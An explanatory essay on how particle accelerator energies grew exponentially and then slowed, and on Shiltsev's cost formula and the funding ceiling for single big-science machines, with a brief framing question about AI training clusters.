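# Particle accelerator energies and the cost ceiling on single big-science machines

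## How particle colliders work and what a cost ceiling is

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to bring subatomic particles close to the speed of light. A collider drives two beams of these particles into each other so that physicists can study what comes out. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 km around at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. From about 1930, the energy of the world's strongest accelerator grew exponentially for roughly half a century. Growth then slowed sharply, although physicists had designs for stronger machines. One explanation is that a single machine had come to cost more than anyone would pay.

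The largest AI training clusters, sets of linked chips that train one model together, have also become single facilities costing billions of dollars. Is the history of colliders any guide to how large these clusters can grow?

### Why physicists want more energy

Physicists measure particle energy in electronvolts. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a voltage difference of one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a TeV is a trillion. Because mass is a form of energy, physicists measure it in the same units. A proton at rest has an energy of about 0.94 GeV.

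A moving particle behaves like a wave whose wavelength shrinks as its energy rises, so higher energies reveal finer detail. Seeing details a billion times smaller takes a billion times the energy, according to *Accelerators and detectors*, from CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors. *Accelerators and detectors* also reproduces a rough timetable by the Nobel laureate Leon Lederman. In 1930 accelerators reached about 100,000 electronvolts and could probe distances of 10⁻¹¹ metres. By 2010 they reached about 10 TeV and 10⁻¹⁹ metres, a hundred million times more energy for a hundred million times finer detail. Lederman added that the machines had also grown in size, complexity and cost.

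The other reason is that a collision can turn energy into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. Resolution improves gradually with energy, but a collider cannot make a given particle below a threshold energy, however many collisions it delivers.

The Bevatron, which Ernest Lawrence commissioned at Berkeley in 1954, is the clearest example of an energy threshold. Physicists wanted to make the antiproton, the antimatter counterpart of the proton. An antiproton only appears together with a new proton or neutron, so a collision has to create about 2 GeV of new mass. The Bevatron fired protons at a stationary target, which wastes much of the beam's energy, and physicists calculated that they needed a beam of about 6 GeV. A 3 GeV accelerator could not have made an antiproton, however long it ran. According to Berkeley Lab, Lawrence and his colleague Edwin McMillan knew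 the required energy and made sure the machine would reach it. The Bevatron reached about 6.5 GeV, and in 1955 a team under Emilio Segrè and Owen Chamberlain counted 60 antiprotons.

The thresholds for producing particular particles determined the energies of CERN's Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), which occupied the LHC's tunnel from 1989 to 2000. Myers (2019) recalls in *The greatest lepton collider* that LEP began at 91 GeV, the mass of the Z boson, and later moved up to around 161 GeV, where pairs of W bosons become possible. In its last years, physicists used it to hunt for the Higgs boson. They expected a Higgs to appear together with a Z, so the collision energy had to cover both masses. According to *A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle* (2014), LEP's record energy of 209 GeV put a Higgs of up to about 117 GeV within reach. The Higgs turned out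 to weigh 125 GeV, so producing it with a Z would have taken about 216 GeV, some 3% more than LEP reached.

### Accelerating, steering and colliding

Particles gain energy in metal chambers called radiofrequency cavities. The electric field inside each cavity switches direction at a fixed rate, and the particles travel in bunches timed to arrive when the field pulls them forward. CERN's *How an accelerator works* describes how dipole magnets bend the beam's path and quadrupole magnets focus it like lenses as it travels through a pipe that pumps have emptied of air. Particles with more energy take stronger magnets to bend.

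In a straight machine, each particle passes through every cavity once, so reaching a higher energy takes a longer machine. Shiltsev (2023), an accelerator physicist at the US laboratory Fermilab, estimates in the survey *Ultimate Colliders* that bringing one beam to 1 TeV takes about 30 km of superconducting cavities, or 10 km of ordinary ones, which can sustain stronger fields. A ring sends the particles through the same few cavities many times, which is how the LHC reaches almost 7 TeV per beam in a 27 km tunnel. A ring also collides the same bunches many times, whereas a straight collider uses each bunch only once. Of the 31 colliders that had operated by 2023, only one, at Stanford, was straight.

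The drawback of rings is that charged particles radiate energy whenever they follow a curve. Light particles lose far more than heavy ones at the same energy, and an electron has about 1/1,836 of a proton's mass. At beam energies around 100 GeV, LEP's electrons lost 3% of their energy on every lap (Schmickler, 2020, *Colliders*), while the loss for protons only begins to matter at TeV energies. The colliders that reach the highest energies therefore use protons, which they collide with other protons or with antiprotons.

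A different advantage of electron–positron colliders (a positron is the electron's antiparticle) is that the whole energy of both beams goes into the collision, because electrons have no known parts. Physicists can know that energy to one part in 100,000. A proton is made of quarks and gluons that share its energy, and only one of these pieces from each proton collides. Shiltsev puts the energy of such a collision at a seventh to a tenth of the nominal figure. By that estimate, the LHC's 14 TeV collisions have an effective energy of about 1.4 to 2 TeV, which is still about seven to ten times LEP's energy.

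What a beam hits matters even more than what it consists of. The collision energy, which physicists call centre-of-mass energy, is the energy available when two particles meet. If a particle of energy $E$ strikes a target of mass $m$ at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. For beam energies far above the masses involved, Spannowsky (2025), in *Searching for New Physics with the Large Hadron Collider*, gives

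$$E_{\text{collision}} \approx \sqrt{2mE} \ \text{(fixed target)}, \qquad E_{\text{collision}} = 2E \ \text{(two equal beams)},$$

with mass in energy units. Against a fixed target, doubling the collision energy takes four times the beam energy. With two beams it takes twice.

At the Bevatron's lower energies the protons' own mass also matters, and the fixed-target formula becomes $E_{\text{collision}}^2 = 2m^2 + 2mE$. The collision must produce three protons and an antiproton, so its energy must be at least $4m$, which gives a minimum of $E = 7m$. The beam proton's own mass accounts for one $m$ of that. The accelerator must supply the other $6m$, or 5.6 GeV, of which only $2m$ ends up as new particles.

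The waste gets worse as energies rise. Schmickler works out that two 7,000 GeV proton beams colliding head-on provide 14,000 GeV, while one of them striking a proton at rest provides about 115 GeV. (Many charts of accelerator history therefore convert colliders to a "fixed-target equivalent energy", the beam energy that would give the same collision energy against a proton at rest.)

Switching to head-on collisions was also a cheap way to raise the energy. According to *Why LHC?* (2010), CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron cost $200 million as a fixed-target machine, and converting it into a proton–antiproton collider cost only about $100 million more. With beams of about 300 GeV, the formulas above give a rise in collision energy from roughly 24 GeV to 600 GeV, a factor of 25, which led to the discovery of the W and Z bosons. This gain is available only once, because after the beams meet head-on,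 further energy has to come from longer machines, stronger magnets or stronger accelerating fields.

Energy above the threshold makes a particle possible, but physicists also need enough collisions to see it. Luminosity measures how many collisions a collider can produce per second. For two beams whose bunches hold $N_1$ and $N_2$ particles and cross $f$ times a second over an area $A$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{N_1 N_2 f}{A}.$$

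The number of reactions of a given kind per second equals the luminosity multiplied by the reaction's "cross-section", a measure of its likelihood expressed as an area. Some reactions are rare. Shiltsev calculates that at the record luminosity of about 2 × 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second, the LHC produces a W and a Z boson together about 1,200 times in a year of operation. Many interesting reactions also become rarer in proportion to the square of the collision energy, so a higher-energy machine needs higher luminosity.

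Luminosity tends to be cheaper to improve than collision energy. Boyle (2026) reports in *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade* that CERN shut the LHC down in June 2026 for an upgrade that should give it up to ten times its original luminosity from 2030. Shiltsev, who expects a fivefold increase, puts the cost at about $1 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion in present-day prices for the LHC itself. The collision energy will stay at about 14 TeV, which shows that a field can keep improving its machines for decades without raising its energy record.

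### The cost ceiling

The cost ceiling is the most that the available funders will commit to one facility, as distinct from the budget of a whole field. The world spends about $4 billion a year on high-energy physics, by Shiltsev's figure, but to reach a record energy, funders have to pay for a whole machine in one place. Ten 1 TeV colliders cannot make a particle whose threshold is 5 TeV, and half a ring produces no collisions.

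Accelerator physicists weigh cost heavily when they compare designs. For a machine at the highest energies, *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) ranks cost second among the criteria, behind energy reach and ahead of power consumption and luminosity.

No funder publishes its cost ceiling, so one has to infer it from what funders have paid for and what they have turned down. Shiltsev describes the highest-energy colliders as often "at the brink of financial and political affordability". To estimate how far future machines could go, he assumes that society will not pay more than three times the cost of the LHC, or about $30 billion, though nobody has measured this limit. He also suggests that the ceiling is gradual, with the chance of approval falling as the second or third power of the cost once a project exceeds what people find reasonable. Doubling the price would then cut the chance to a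 quarter or an eighth. I would not rely on the exponent, which comes from the distribution of property prices, but a gradual decline seems more realistic than a fixed limit.

The energy a collider can reach under a cost ceiling depends on the price per TeV, so a cheaper kind of magnet or cavity raises that energy even if the budget stays the same. The ceiling can also change, for example when more countries agree to share the cost.

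### Three ways for a trend to stop

Collider energy could have stalled because a law of nature set a limit, because nobody would pay for a more powerful machine, or because physicists lacked reasons to build one. Each of these causes should leave different evidence.

If a law of nature sets the limit, designs stop at about the same energy whatever the budget. Electrons in rings come close to this. Shiltsev calculates the collision energy at which a particle would radiate away all its energy in a single lap of a ring with a bending radius of 10 km. This is about 1 TeV for electrons and about 25,000 TeV for protons. The proton figure is nearly two thousand times what the LHC reaches, so radiation loss cannot be what holds proton colliders at 14 TeV. A design on paper is weaker evidence than a working prototype. Some proposals rely on magnets that no one can yet make in quantity, and their price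 should include the years of research those magnets need.

If price limits accelerator energy, we should find detailed designs with cost estimates, physicists who want the machine, and funders who refuse it, cancel it or stretch out its construction. Energy should also jump when someone finds a cheaper way to reach it, as it did at the Super Proton Synchrotron.

If physicists lacked reasons to build a stronger collider, they would stop asking for more energy, or put other instruments first even when the collider was affordable. The most persuasive reason to build is a predicted particle with a known energy threshold, even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Herwig Schopper, who led the DESY laboratory in Hamburg before he led CERN, told CERN Courier that DESY spent 5 million marks on more power for its PETRA collider because theorists had "guaranteed" a top quark lighter than 25 GeV.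 The top quark weighs about 173 GeV. CERN had no such guarantee for the later, higher-energy phase of its LEP collider, but went ahead anyway.

In practice, these causes are hard to separate. Funders will pay more for a machine that promises more, so "too expensive" can mean "not interesting enough at that price". Physical laws also affect how much a machine costs. The useful cases for identifying a cost ceiling are therefore those where physicists clearly wanted the energy and knew how to reach it.

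LEP's missing 3% of energy is a small example of a cost ceiling. Radiation losses in a ring rise as the fourth power of the beam energy, so going from 209 to 216 GeV would have meant replacing about 15% more energy on every lap. No law of physics prevented this. Ellis (2026), in *The search for the Higgs Boson and the EBH mechanism*, writes that it would have taken substantial extra investment in accelerating cavities in the 1990s, and that people feared the expense would jeopardise the LHC. Physicists wanted to find the Higgs, but the price stopped them, specifically because the LHC needed the same money.

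CERN faced a related choice in the autumn of 2000, when a few collisions at LEP hinted at a Higgs boson with a mass of about 115 GeV. The laboratory's leaders at the time recall in CERN's *At work on LEP, the world’s most powerful electron–positron collider* that another year of running would have cost about 120 million Swiss francs and delayed the LHC. The research board split eight votes to eight, and the directorate closed the machine. The Higgs turned out to have a mass of 125 GeV, so LEP would still have had too little energy to produce it during the extra year.

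## The Livingston plot of accelerator energies since 1930

The Livingston plot, the usual record of how accelerators grew, charts beam energy against the year each machine first ran. M. Stanley Livingston was Lawrence's main collaborator on the first cyclotrons in the early 1930s and later held senior posts at several American accelerator laboratories, according to the biography *Livingston, Milton Stanley*. He published the chart in his 1954 book *High-Energy Accelerators*. *Livingston plot*, an article in the particle physics magazine *Symmetry*, credits him with noticing that new machines raised the energy record tenfold every six years.

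The same claim appears in *Particle Accelerators*, which Livingston wrote with J. P. Blewett in 1962. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) quotes their statement that, on a logarithmic scale, "the envelope of the points is remarkably close to a ...". Each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies the energy by ten, so a straight line means exponential growth. The envelope joins only the highest points, so the claim applies to record-holders, not to the many smaller machines below them.

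Later versions of the plot give similar rates. *Big and Small* (2010) puts the rise at a factor of ten billion in 60 years, or tenfold every six years. Palmer's line in *High Energy Colliders* rises by a factor of 33 per decade, or tenfold every 6.6 years.

The logarithmic scale also has a physical justification. King points out in *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* that the masses of the known particles are spread fairly evenly along such a scale. If that pattern continues, going from 100 to 1,000 GeV offers about as good a chance of finding something new as going from 1 to 10 GeV did. Exponential growth in energy would then produce only a steady rate of discovery.

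### Why the plot uses fixed-target equivalent energy

Until 1971, every record machine fired its beam at a stationary target, so beam energy was a fair way to compare them. Colliders broke the comparison. To keep them on the same chart, physicists convert each one to its fixed-target equivalent energy. Squaring the fixed-target formula $E_{\text{collision}} \approx \sqrt{2mE}$ and solving for the beam energy gives

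$$E_{\text{equivalent}} \approx \frac{E_{\text{collision}}^2}{2m},$$

where $m$ is the proton's mass, 0.938 GeV. For the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV, this is $14{,}000^2 / 1.876$, or about 104 million GeV. The LHC therefore appears on the plot at roughly 100,000 TeV, although each of its beams carries only 7 TeV. The unit is easy to misread: Symmetry printed the plot without explaining it and had to publish a correction.

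The conversion squares the collision energy, so a collider with ten times the collision energy sits a hundred times higher on the plot. Tenfold growth every six years on the plot therefore corresponds to tenfold growth every twelve years in collision energy.

In *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, says it is unsure why physicists use this metric, except that it allows comparison with early machines. That is probably the main reason. Panofsky and Breidenbach (1999), in a review for *Reviews of Modern Physics*, considered collision energy more relevant. They plotted it separately, dividing the figures for proton colliders by 6 to 10 because a proton's quarks and gluons share its energy. The growth still looked exponential, though over a shorter period.

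A machine imagined by the physicist Enrico Fermi is an early example of how much an accelerator's stated energy depends on whether it refers to the beam or the collision. In a 1954 talk, Fermi described a ring around the Earth with a magnetic field of 2 tesla. Battaglia (2007), in *The International Linear Collider*, gives its beam energy as 5,000 TeV and says that Fermi used Livingston's curve to predict a completion date of 1994 and a cost of $170 billion. (*Big and Small* credits Fermi with being the first to present the curve.) Scientific American's *Next-Gen Particle Accelerators to Surpass Large Hadron Collider* gives the machine's energy as 3 TeV. The figures are consistent because a 5,000 TeV proton striking a proton at rest gives a collision energy of about 3 TeV.

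The LHC, which has a ring about 4 km in radius and cost around $10 billion, passed 3 TeV in 2010. Fermi's cost estimate was far too high because he assumed a stationary target and weaker magnets than engineers later built. His estimated date was about 16 years too early.

### How each method reached its limit

The earliest accelerators pushed particles through a single large voltage. They could not reach energies much above 10 MeV (million electronvolts), according to Panofsky and Breidenbach, partly because the tubes could not withstand higher voltages.

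Lawrence's cyclotron accelerated particles by applying a modest voltage many times. A magnet bent their path into a spiral, and they gained energy each time they crossed a gap. At low speeds, a lap takes the same time whatever the particle's energy, so the voltage could alternate at a constant rate. The first practical cyclotron was 32 cm across and reached 1.22 MeV in January 1932 (Zimmermann 2018, *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*). The method fails as particles approach the speed of light because they gain energy while barely speeding up, so their laps take longer and they fall out of step with the voltage.

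Vladimir Veksler in 1944 and Edwin McMillan in 1945 independently realised that particles arriving slightly early or late could receive a different push, which would bring them back towards the bunch. This "phase stability" let engineers change the frequency or the magnetic field during acceleration without losing the beam. In a synchrotron, the field rises with the particles' energy and keeps them on a circle of fixed radius. The magnets therefore only have to cover a narrow ring, whereas a cyclotron's magnet covers a whole disc. The Bevatron, a synchrotron, reached about 6 GeV in 1954.

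The next obstacle was magnet size, because particles in these early synchrotrons strayed widely from their path and the magnets needed large openings. Strong focusing, which Nicholas Christofilos proposed in 1950 and Livingston and two colleagues proposed independently in 1952, narrowed the beam with alternating magnetic lenses, so the magnets could be smaller. One lens squeezes the beam in a given direction and the next spreads it, but a pair with a gap between them focuses the beam overall. According to Panofsky and Breidenbach, strong focusing widened the range of energies that laboratories could reach economically.

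The Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS) at Brookhaven, in New York State, used strong focusing to reach 33 GeV in 1960. Fermilab's main ring reached 200 GeV in March 1972 and ran at 400 GeV by 1975, according to *Accelerators Beyond The Tevatron?* (2010). Robert Wilson, Fermilab's director, had called an earlier 200 GeV design "much too conservative". He doubled the target energy, brought the schedule forward by a year and lowered the construction cost.

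By then, colliding beams had taken the record on the plot. CERN's Intersecting Storage Rings, which started in 1971, held two proton beams of up to 31 GeV each. Each beam had slightly less energy than the AGS's, but their head-on collisions were equivalent to those of a 2,100 GeV beam hitting a fixed target. Collisions in CERN's proton–antiproton collider reached 540 GeV in the early 1980s. Fermilab then built the Tevatron, the first accelerator with superconducting magnets, which carry current without resistance and produce stronger fields than iron magnets can. Its beams eventually reached 980 GeV in a ring the same size as the 400 GeV machine's.

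*Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program* (Tigner, 1981) describes how, with each of these methods, energy rises quickly at first, then levels off as laboratories exploit the method fully. The plot's straight line appears only when a new method arrives in time to replace the old one. Methods often became too expensive before they reached their physical limits. Wolfgang Panofsky, who led the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, explains in *High Energy Physics Horizons* (1973) that even when a machine's cost rises only in proportion to its energy, the method soon becomes uncompetitive.

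The table below compares record-setting accelerators with a line that starts at the 1932 cyclotron's energy and rises tenfold every six years. The table gives collider energies as fixed-target equivalents, as the Livingston plot does.

| Year | Machine | What was new | Energy | Energy on the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1932 | Berkeley cyclotron | Repeated acceleration in a spiral | 1.22 MeV | 1.22 MeV |
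| 1954 | Bevatron | Large proton synchrotron | 6 GeV | 5.7 GeV |
| 1960 | AGS | Strong focusing | 33 GeV | 57 GeV |
| 1971 | Intersecting Storage Rings | Colliding proton beams | 2,100 GeV | 3,900 GeV |
| 1981 | CERN's proton–antiproton collider | Antiprotons in an existing ring | 155 TeV | 180 TeV |
| 1987 | Tevatron | Superconducting magnets | 1,700 TeV | 1,800 TeV |
| 2022 | LHC | Larger ring, stronger magnets | 99,000 TeV | 1.2 billion TeV |

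These machines stay within a factor of two of the line for 55 years, while the energy grows more than a billionfold. The LHC falls below the line by a factor of about 12,000. It is also the only machine after the first whose advance came mainly from enlarging and improving the previous method.

### Measuring the slowdown

Collision energy rose from 1.8 TeV at the Tevatron in 1987 to 13.6 TeV at the LHC in 2022. That is a 7.6-fold rise, or 57-fold in the plot's units, which is about 1.8 factors of ten in 35 years. The old rate would have given 5.8 factors of ten, which would have required an LHC collision energy of about 1,500 TeV.

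The result does not depend much on the end date. The LHC had already reached 13 TeV by 2015, a gain of 1.7 factors of ten in 28 years, compared with 4.7 at the old rate.

The choice of baseline matters more. King fitted a line to colliders alone and found that collision energy rose tenfold every 13 years. In 2000, he calculated that the LHC, then due to open in 2005, would need 42 TeV to stay on this line. The same formula gives about 840 TeV for 2022. *Modern and Future Colliders* puts the growth at tenfold per decade until the early 1990s. Extending that rate from the Tevatron gives about 5,700 TeV for the same year. The LHC is therefore between 60 and 400 times below the trend in collision energy, depending on the baseline.

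The slowdown was also uneven. The Tevatron held the record until 30 November 2009, when the LHC circulated beams of 1.18 TeV, as beamjockey noted that day. Between 1987 and 2009, the Tevatron's collision energy rose by only 9%, to 1.96 TeV. The LHC then raised the record about sevenfold in a few years. Two record-holders since 1987 are too few to fit a meaningful new growth rate, and a single extra machine would change the result. King notes that the Superconducting Super Collider, a 40 TeV machine that the United States cancelled in 1993, would have been above his line if it had been running by 2000. By his formula, it would have fallen below the line by about 2005, so it would have delayed the slowdown by only a few years unless a more powerful machine followed.

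AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in the same history. It modelled data from a chart in a Cornell University accelerator course as a single exponential, then searched for machines that delivered more than ten years of progress at once. It found none, whether it measured particle energy or collision energy. This suggests that even colliding beams were part of a fairly steady sequence of improvements. However, the test was not designed to detect a slowdown, so the single exponential is not evidence that growth continued.

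### Falling unit costs and rising totals

Tigner told a 1981 accelerator conference that the energy available to experimenters had risen about ten-millionfold in 50 years, while the cost per unit of beam energy had fallen about a millionfold. By these figures, a leading machine cost about ten times more at the end of that period than at the beginning. Tigner warned that even if unit costs kept falling at the historical rate, new machines would take up a growing share of the field's resources.

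Estimates of the fall in cost per unit of energy vary widely. Panofsky and Breidenbach put it at only a factor of about 10,000 over a longer period, and in 1973 Panofsky said that the investment per machine had risen by a factor of 10 to 100. In all of these estimates, energy grew faster than unit costs fell.

These unit costs also depend on the plot's use of fixed-target equivalent energy, which favours colliders. Zimmermann uses collision energy instead, and finds that the cost per GeV fell 200-fold, from about 60 million Swiss francs for CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which opened in 1959, to 0.3 million for the LHC, in 2008 prices. The Proton Synchrotron's 28 GeV beam gave collisions of about 7 GeV, so collision energy rose some 1,900-fold between the two machines, while total cost rose roughly tenfold. In fixed-target equivalent energy, the cost per GeV would have fallen about 400,000-fold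 for the same rise in total cost.

Much of the remaining growth came from building larger machines. According to Zimmermann, the LHC's diameter is about 30,000 times larger than the 1932 cyclotron's, and its beam energy is several million times higher. Better technology accounts for only a factor of 100 to 1,000 of the energy increase.

As machines became more expensive, laboratories ran fewer of them. Tigner saw this happening in 1981. In *High-Energy Particle Colliders*, Shiltsev (2014) counts nine colliders operating worldwide in the early 1990s and five in the early 2010s. Concentrating money on fewer machines can keep the energy record rising for a while, but no further savings are possible once only one large machine is left.

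In 1973, before growth slowed, the accelerator physicist Panofsky said, "Clearly this growth cannot go on forever," although he still thought the technology had room to improve. He was also concerned that laboratories had to plan their next machine before they had finished the last, because energy rose tenfold every six years but a new machine took about ten years from proposal to completion. He said funders and the public were already criticising laboratories for this.

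A decade later, Panofsky was more pessimistic. *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* (Panofsky, 1983) divides the known designs into those whose cost rises in proportion to collision energy and those whose cost rises with its square. (In a formula Shiltsev later fitted to large accelerators, cost rises more slowly.) No known design became cheaper per unit of energy as it grew, though past growth had depended on falling unit costs. Inventions had produced those savings, and Panofsky could not see where the next large saving would come from.

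Panofsky illustrated the difficulty with a proposed 20 TeV proton machine on cheap desert land. Its supporters had suggested a cost of $750 million, or about $40 per MeV. He estimated that building the Tevatron from scratch would have cost about $500 per MeV. At that rate, the desert machine would have cost $10 billion. He thought the historical trend could continue at $40 per MeV but doubted that anyone could afford a great leap in energy at $500.

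Panofsky also acknowledged that, apart from the W and Z bosons and the top quark, he knew of hardly any predicted particles with a clear energy threshold, which made it difficult to justify any particular energy for the next machine. This lack of targets weakens a purely financial explanation of the slowdown. Panofsky still saw a case for higher energies, arguing that past accelerators had usually made their most important discoveries in areas that their designers had not used to justify them.

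Panofsky's own counterexample to his pessimism was a forecast Luis Alvarez made near the end of the Second World War. Alvarez calculated that a cyclotron's cost rose with the cube of its energy, while a linear proton accelerator's rose only in proportion to its energy, so linear machines would eventually be cheaper. The arithmetic was right, but phase stability and strong focusing then made circular machines far cheaper. Panofsky hoped that another invention would prove him wrong in the same way. Without one, he expected only a small number of further proton colliders before the drive to higher energies "will have to come to an end". Physicists have since pursued several candidates, including acceleration in plasma, but the LHC still steers protons around a ring with superconducting magnets, as the Tevatron did.

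## How a collider's cost rises with energy, and where physics sets limits

In 1983, Panofsky doubted that anyone could afford a great leap in energy, based on designs whose cost rose at least in proportion to their energy. Cost figures from later decades suggest a slower rise. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, collected the costs of 17 machines and reduced them to a formula with three inputs. Shiltsev (2019), in *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators*, says the formula was very useful for rough estimates in the US and European planning discussions of 2013 to 2019.

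### A cost formula from 17 machines

Shiltsev restated every cost in 2014 dollars as a total project cost, the US convention that includes staff, research, management, inflation and contingency. He then split each total into parts. Civil construction depends mainly on the tunnel length $L$, the hardware that accelerates and steers the beam on the energy $E$, and the electrical and cooling infrastructure on the power $P$ that the site draws. For a collider, $E$ is the collision energy. The formula is

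$$\text{Total project cost} = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{L}{10\ \text{km}}} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{E}{1\ \text{TeV}}} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{P}{100\ \text{MW}}}.$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are $2 billion, while $\beta$ depends on the technology. It is $1 billion for ordinary magnets, $2 billion for superconducting magnets, $8 billion for ordinary accelerating cavities and $10 billion for superconducting cavities.

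Proton rings reach the highest energies because magnets cost less than cavities for the same energy. According to the formula, $10 billion of hardware buys 1 TeV with superconducting cavities in a straight machine, or 25 TeV with superconducting magnets in a ring. A proton's constituents share its energy, so the ring's effective energy is 2.5 to 3.6 TeV, which is still higher than the straight machine's.

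The formula matches the 17 costs to within about 30%, so the top of its range is nearly twice the bottom. It was fitted to these same costs, so the match doesn't show that it can predict new ones. Ten of the 17 costs are themselves estimates, for machines that were only proposed or were cancelled. The coefficient for superconducting magnets, which matters most for high energies, comes from five machines. Two of them were 40 TeV designs that nobody finished, and the LHC is the only completed one above 1 TeV.

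### Three proton colliders compared

The table applies the formula to the LHC as if CERN had built it on an empty site, to the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), and to a 100 TeV proton ring of the kind CERN began studying in 2014. Costs are in billions of 2014 dollars.

| | LHC on a new site | SSC | 100 TeV ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tunnel length | 27 km | 87 km | 100 km |
| Collision energy | 14 TeV | 40 TeV | 100 TeV |
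| Site power | 40 MW | 100 MW | 400 MW |
| Tunnel term | 3.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Magnet term | 7.5 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| Power term | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 12.0 | 20.5 | 30.3 |
| Cost per TeV | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The 100 TeV ring would cost two and a half times as much as the LHC in total, but almost two-thirds less per TeV.

The real LHC cost less than the table suggests because CERN already had the tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed it. Shiltsev puts its cost at $7–11 billion on the same basis. In *Ultimate Colliders*, Shiltsev estimates that an existing chain of feeder accelerators can save up to a third of the total cost.

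A collider on the Livingston plot's old exponential trend would have needed to reach about 1,500 TeV by 2022. With superconducting magnets at the 2014 price, the formula's magnet term alone would be about $77 billion, though this is a rough figure because it extrapolates far beyond the data. Staying on the trend would have required much cheaper technology as well as larger machines.

### Why cost rises more slowly than energy

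Part of any accelerator's cost has little to do with its energy. Even a small machine needs managers, designers, a research programme and a source of particles. Shiltsev compares this with power stations, which would cost a substantial sum even with almost no capacity. A square root is a convenient description of a cost curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Component costs follow a similar pattern. Cost rises roughly as the square root of length for about 100 tunnels in several countries, and as the square root of capacity for electrical transformers.

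Mass production also lowers costs. *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders* (Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation of proposals for the US particle physics community, assumes that the $n$-th copy of a component costs $c_1/n^b$, where $c_1$ is the cost of the first and $b$ is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. At $b = 0.3$, doubling the number of copies makes the latest one about 19% cheaper. Superconducting accelerating modules cost about $4 million each in a batch of 50 and $2 million in a batch of 100, and the paper projects $1 million each for 6,000. Under this rule, the total cost of $n$ copies rises as $n^{1-b}$, a power of 0.6 to 0.8, so mass production alone gives a steeper rise than a square root.

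The square roots in the formula are approximations. When Shiltsev fitted each part separately, the best exponents were 0.55 for tunnels, 0.46 for superconducting magnets and 0.53 for superconducting cavities, all close to one half. For power infrastructure the best exponent was 1.0, meaning that cost rose in direct proportion, but he used a square root there too to keep the formula simple. Using the linear fit instead would add about $3 billion to the estimate for the 100 TeV ring.

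A more serious problem is that larger machines have often used better technology. As Shiltsev acknowledges, the formula seems to include the technical progress that came with past increases in energy. Costs would probably rise faster than the formula predicts if engineers simply built a bigger version of today's machine.

In 1996, Palmer and Gallardo found a steeper rise in *Future Colliders*. In their sample, cost rose as a machine's length to the power of 0.85. The useful energy of proton colliders rose as length to the power of 1.3, because magnets were improving. Together, these trends imply that cost rises as energy to the power of about 0.65.

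These exponents lead to very different prices. If building the LHC on a new site would cost $12 billion, a 100 TeV ring would cost $32 billion under square-root scaling, $43 billion with an exponent of 0.65, and $86 billion if cost rose in proportion to energy.

Roser and colleagues priced magnets, tunnels, cavities and other components separately in a 30-parameter model, which reproduced the costs of six recent accelerators to within 20%. For a 100 TeV ring on a new site, they estimated $30–50 billion in 2021 dollars, excluding contingency and inflation during construction. Adding those items at the group's own rates and converting to 2014 dollars gives about $38–64 billion. Shiltsev's estimate of $30 billion, plus or minus $9 billion, is therefore probably too low, although its upper end just reaches that range.

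The group also refitted the simple formula to about four dozen costs and kept its square roots. In *Ultimate Colliders*, Shiltsev describes a revised version as accurate to within a factor of two. That seems a more realistic error than 30% for a machine several times larger than any yet built.

### Why American and European estimates differ

A collider's published price depends heavily on whether it follows European or US accounting. European estimates traditionally include the industrial contracts for tunnels and components, and list the laboratory's own staff separately in person-years. A US total project cost also includes staff, pre-construction research and design, management, overheads, inflation and contingency. Shiltsev estimates that the US figure is 2 to 2.5 times the European one for the same machine.

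Roser and colleagues break this factor down into multipliers on the cost of hardware and construction: 1.36 for labour, 1.10 for management, 1.075 for earlier research, 1.15 for inflation over about ten years of building, and 1.35 for contingency. Together these come to 2.5, with labour and contingency accounting for most of it.

CERN still follows the European convention. In *Comparative evaluation of future collider options*, Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues (2025) exclude contingency, future inflation, research before approval, spare parts and CERN's own staff from their construction costs. The three electron–positron colliders they compare would each need 10,000 to 15,000 person-years of staff time. At CERN's average of 210,000 Swiss francs a year, that would add 2.1 to 3.2 billion francs to the cost of each collider.

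The European convention makes some sense for an international project, where laboratories contribute staff already on their payrolls. But it can badly mislead anyone who compares two headline prices. TESLA, a linear collider that DESY proposed in Hamburg, had a published cost of €3.14 billion in 2000. Shiltsev restates it as $11–14 billion in 2014 dollars. Part of the difference comes from inflation and exchange rates, but most of it comes from the accounting.

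### What the world could afford

Shiltsev also made a simple estimate of the cost ceiling. In 2014 the world was spending about $3 billion a year on particle physics. If no more than a third of that could go to building one collider, and construction took about a decade, the collider could cost at most about $10 billion.

By the formula, the $10 billion ceiling is too low to build even the LHC from scratch. A collider built on a new site for that amount, with the LHC's ratios of tunnel length and power to energy, would reach roughly 10 TeV. The SSC would have cost twice the ceiling, and a 100 TeV ring would cost three times as much as the ceiling.

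The one-third share is the weakest part of the estimate. Shiltsev gives no evidence for it, and past spending suggests it may be too high. In *Ultimate Colliders*, he says that spending on large accelerator projects typically peaked at $0.2–0.5 billion a year, well below the $1 billion a year that his estimate requires. At $0.5 billion a year, a $10 billion machine would take 20 years to pay for.

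The supply of experts is another reason to doubt that spending could go much faster. By accelerator builders' rule of thumb, one expert can sensibly spend about $1 million a year. Shiltsev estimated that the world had at most 1,200 to 1,500 such experts, enough to spend perhaps $1.5 billion a year if they all worked on the same machine. A $30 billion collider would then take at least 20 years, unless laboratories first trained many more people. The rule is crude, though. Under the plan for the International Linear Collider, a proposed electron–positron machine, 1,600 trained people would spend $7.8 billion over eight years, or about $0.6 million per person each year.

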